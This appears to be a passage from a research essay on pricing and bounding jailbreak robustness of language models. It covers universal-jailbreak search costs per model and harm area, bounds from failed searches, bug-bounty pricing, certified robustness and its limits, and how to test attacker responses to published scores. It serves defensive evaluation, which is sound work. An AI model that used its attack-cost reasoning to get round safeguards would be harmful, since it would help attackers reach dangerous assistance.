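Timm and colleagues set out in an appendix how they turn a search for universal jailbreaks into dollars. Leaving out some refinements, the estimate is

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × a correction for near-duplicates.

The imagined attacker first tries each candidate, meaning one combination of jailbreak techniques, on 8 requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. The attacker then runs a full test of 103 requests on each remaining candidate. This is enough requests to give an 80% chance of accepting a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and a 5% chance of accepting one that works 75% of the time.

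Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and 10% of candidates survive the first screen. The average candidate then needs 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, which cost about 88 cents. If one candidate in 50 is universal, the search costs about $44, and correcting for duplicates by a factor of 1.5 raises that to $66. An attacker who gave every candidate the full test would pay $386.

The real estimates are just as sensitive to the attacker's method. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro to get help with cyberattacks costs $581 with the screen and about $6,200 without it. As the team varied the size of the screen, the median cost across the five areas of harm ranged from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini and from $122 to $925 for Grok 4.5. Grok was always cheaper to break, so the ranking of the two models is much more reliable than the prices.

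The order of the areas is less certain. The leaderboard uses a simpler figure, total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, and by that measure cyberattacks are the cheapest area to jailbreak on Grok, at $24. The appendix's figure for cyberattacks is $206, the highest of the four areas where the team found any universal jailbreaks.

The duplicate correction is also debatable. It raises the price when the successful candidates are variations on one idea, but a random search is as likely to find one of ten similar jailbreaks as one of ten different ones. Similarity matters more after a repair, because one fix may block all ten.

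### No success in 1,000 tries

The 0.3% limit for the two strongest models on FAR.AI's leaderboard comes from solving (1 − p)^1000 = 5%, where p is each candidate's chance of working and (1 − p)^1000 is the chance that 1,000 independent candidates all fail. A tester who has no successes in 1,000 tries can therefore be 95% confident that a success takes more than about 330 tries on average.

If an event has not occurred in n tries, a shortcut for estimating the upper limit on its rate is 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this shortcut to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only a death rate above about 3%.

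The 330 tries are an average, and at a success rate of 0.3%, one attacker in four would succeed within 100 tries. If the grader would miss a quarter of successful jailbreaks, the limit on the success rate rises to 0.4% and the average falls to 250 tries.

Timm and colleagues use this bound for their floor of about $14,200. The floor is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every area and for Grok and Gemini in biology. It reflects how far the testers searched, so a system with this floor might break at $15,000 or might be impossible to break.

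*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparing such a bound with an ordinary estimate can also mislead. Suppose one system fails once in 100 tries and another never fails in 100. The estimated failure rate for the first is 1%, while the upper bound for the second is 3%. A table that put these numbers side by side would make the second system look worse, even though it failed less often.

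The bound also applies only to the search that produced it. On Gemini, the expert's candidates were about 26 times as likely to work as random ones. The expert's 500 failures on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol give a separate bound of 0.6% on the expert's success rate. Neither bound applies to adaptive attacks.

Such a cost floor can fall without any change to the system. If testing a candidate costs $40, then 334 candidates cost about $13,400. If the price of computation halves, the floor drops to about $6,700. A search whose candidates work ten times as often could then lower it to about $670. Publication may speed this up, because attackers who read that random search fails will switch to other methods. An evaluator should therefore publish the date, the prices, the number of tries and the type of search with the dollar figure, so that others can recalculate it.

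### A market price for flaws

Schechter proposed using rewards to measure a product's cost to break. A company can show that a rival's product is weak by offering a reward for an exploitable flaw in it. If someone sells one for $5,000, the cost to break the product is at most $5,000, since a criminal could have bought the flaw at that price. The company can show that its own product is strong by keeping a reward open, repairing every reported flaw and waiting for the reports to stop. If a $50,000 reward then goes unclaimed, the company can argue that breaking the product costs at least $50,000, because anyone who could do it for less would have taken the profit. The security company RSA offered up to $200,000 for breaking the keys used in its encryption.

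An open reward accounts for new attack techniques better than a single test does. If a new technique brings the cost of an attack below $50,000, someone should collect the reward, and the company then has to withdraw its claim until it fixes the flaw.

The argument depends on finders wanting the money and trusting the company to pay. Someone who expects a 50% chance of payment, perhaps because another person may report the flaw first, will value a $50,000 reward at $25,000. A person who wants help with a weapon may not sell at any price. The lower limit also depends on repairing every known flaw, which can take much longer for a jailbreak that exploits a general weakness than for an ordinary software bug.

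### Mathematical guarantees

Certified robustness is a proof that changes to an input, up to a stated size, cannot change a system's decision. The usual method, randomized smoothing, makes many randomly altered copies of a request, runs a safety detector on each and averages the verdicts. Changing a word or two of the request hardly changes the set of copies, so we can calculate the most the average could move. If a request's average harm score is 0.9 and changing two tokens can lower it by at most 0.3, no two-token change can get the request past a detector that blocks anything above 0.5.

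Such a proof remains true however much attackers know, but it covers very little. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certified a detector built on GPT-4o against changes to about 2 tokens on average. They certified a different detector against changes to 6.4 tokens on average, assuming the attacker could alter only a block of text added to the request. A real attacker can reword the entire request. The guarantee also covers only altered versions of requests that the detector already blocks, so it gives no protection against requests the detector misses.

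Chen and colleagues also show why failed attacks can't replace a proof. Their strongest attack, designed with full knowledge of each defence, cut the refusal rate to almost zero for most of the non-random defences. Models with randomised defences still refused 62% to 88% of the time. The researchers think those figures are much too favourable, because randomness makes a successful attack harder to find but not impossible. The true refusal rate lies between the minimum guaranteed by the proof and the rate measured under the best attack, and for these defences that range is wide.

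Some certificates depend on assumptions that attackers could break. SmoothLLM, the first formal certificate against jailbreaks, assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that attacks succeed gradually less often as more characters change, and assumes only that the attack fails with at least a stated probability. That probability comes from tests of known attacks, so someone could try to design an attack that still works after more changes.

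Guarantees also weaken over a conversation. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 95%, the guarantee for the whole conversation falls to 60% (0.95^10) after ten turns and 36% after twenty. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) obtains better bounds by assuming that a conversation well within the safe range tends to stay there. It estimates the strength of that tendency from samples, so the result is partly a measurement. The formal guarantee covers small edits to a reference message, such as five changed characters, but not gradual persuasion by an attacker.

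### Measures for the whole market

All of these measures describe one system, while many attackers can choose among several. A market-wide measure could give the lowest cost to break any system that attackers can reach and that is capable enough for their purpose. Here is an invented market:

| System | Capability score | Cost to break |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $50 |
| B | 60 | $300 |
| C (downloadable) | 65 | $20 |
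| D | 80 | $14,000 |

An attacker who needs a capability of 50 pays $20, and one who needs 70 pays $14,000. If B's developer raises its cost to $10,000, neither figure changes, because C is still available. If someone releases a downloadable model with a capability of 82 and a cost of $20, the attacker who needs 70 pays $20 instead of $14,000, even though D is as strong as before.

This measure stays valid when attackers read it because it assumes that they pick the cheapest suitable system. It overstates the danger from attackers who can't use that system. For example, someone without the hardware to run C would have to pay $300 for a capability of 50, so evaluators should state which kinds of access the measure assumes. The measure also doesn't reflect real improvements by B's developer, so it is a poor replacement for individual scores.

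Another option is the average attack success rate weighted by each system's share of real attacks, Σ s_i p_i, where s_i is system i's share and p_i is the rate at which those attacks succeed. This average rose from 10% to 18% in the example of four systems and a ranking. It describes a past period, so it stays accurate for that period even after attackers change their behaviour. Companies can't count successful attacks that they never notice, so an evaluator would have to combine attack shares from the companies' traffic with success rates from its own tests, using the kinds of attack seen in that traffic. It should also publish the number of attacks, because a higher success rate with far fewer attempts can mean less harm.

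### How to test for a response to publication

An evaluator could measure how attackers respond to published scores by releasing each developer's score on a randomly chosen date. Participating developers would record attack attempts from several months before the first release until several months after the last. They would all receive their own results privately on the same day, so that later differences between them came from publication and not from the private report. The American spam experiment also separated these two effects.

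Publishing scores for different systems at different times makes comparisons between them misleading if attackers move from one system to another. Suppose two systems each receive 1,000 attempts a week, and the evaluator publishes a bad score for only one of them. If 100 attempts move to that system, it receives 1,100 and the other receives 900. The difference is 200, although only 100 attempts moved and the total stayed the same. The system without a published score is a poor comparison because publication affected it too.

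The evaluator can reduce this problem by also staggering the release by kind of harm. It might draw lots to decide the order, then publish every system's fraud scores in March and hacking scores in June. Few people who want help with fraud will accept help with hacking instead, so hacking attempts from March to June provide a fairly clean comparison. With only a few kinds of harm, chance could still produce a false result, so the evaluator would need to repeat the draw over several rounds.

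The records should include systems that the ranking leaves out. If attempts on ranked systems fall by 300 a week while attempts on unranked ones rise by 200, attackers switching systems may account for two-thirds of the apparent improvement. Downloadable models are the hardest to include because nobody sees what people do with their own copies. Download counts and records from companies that host these models would give a rough idea of their use.

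The evaluator should also announce when it will retest the systems, for example 90 days after publication, so that it can't wait for a moment that favours its conclusion. Rerunning the old attacks would show what developers had repaired, and new adaptive attacks would show whether other weaknesses remained.

New models, price changes, news stories and widely shared jailbreaks can all change attack traffic. Random timing helps with events that affect every kind of harm alike, but if a new hacking technique spread in June, the resulting change in traffic would still look like an effect of the hacking scores. Companies should therefore keep a dated log of such events, including changes to their own safeguards.

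The share of attempts a company detects can also change, which it can check by having testers plant known attack attempts in its traffic. Suppose it detects 60% of the planted attempts before publication and 75% afterwards, while the number of real attempts it detects rises from 600 to 900. The estimated true numbers are 600/0.6 = 1,000 and 900/0.75 = 1,200, so attempts rose by about 20%, although detections rose by 50%.

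A single attacker can also make many of the attempts. If one person makes 300 of the 1,000 attempts in a week and then moves to another system, it looks like a large shift in the market. The study should therefore count attackers as well as attempts. It would need about 330 attackers before publication and 330 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 35% in the share who choose the weakest system. That may be possible for fraud or hacking. Probably far too few people seek help with biological weapons, so the experiment could not show whether publishing safety scores for that risk is safe.

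Developers would have to share the number of attempts and of distinct attackers, the number of attempts blocked, the broad type of method, and the results of the planted attempts, all broken down by system, week and kind of harm. To detect attackers switching between companies, the study would also need to recognise the same attacker at both, for example through coded versions of payment details or repeated prompts. An independent body could match the codes and release only totals, which would protect customers' privacy and keep companies from studying each other's weaknesses.
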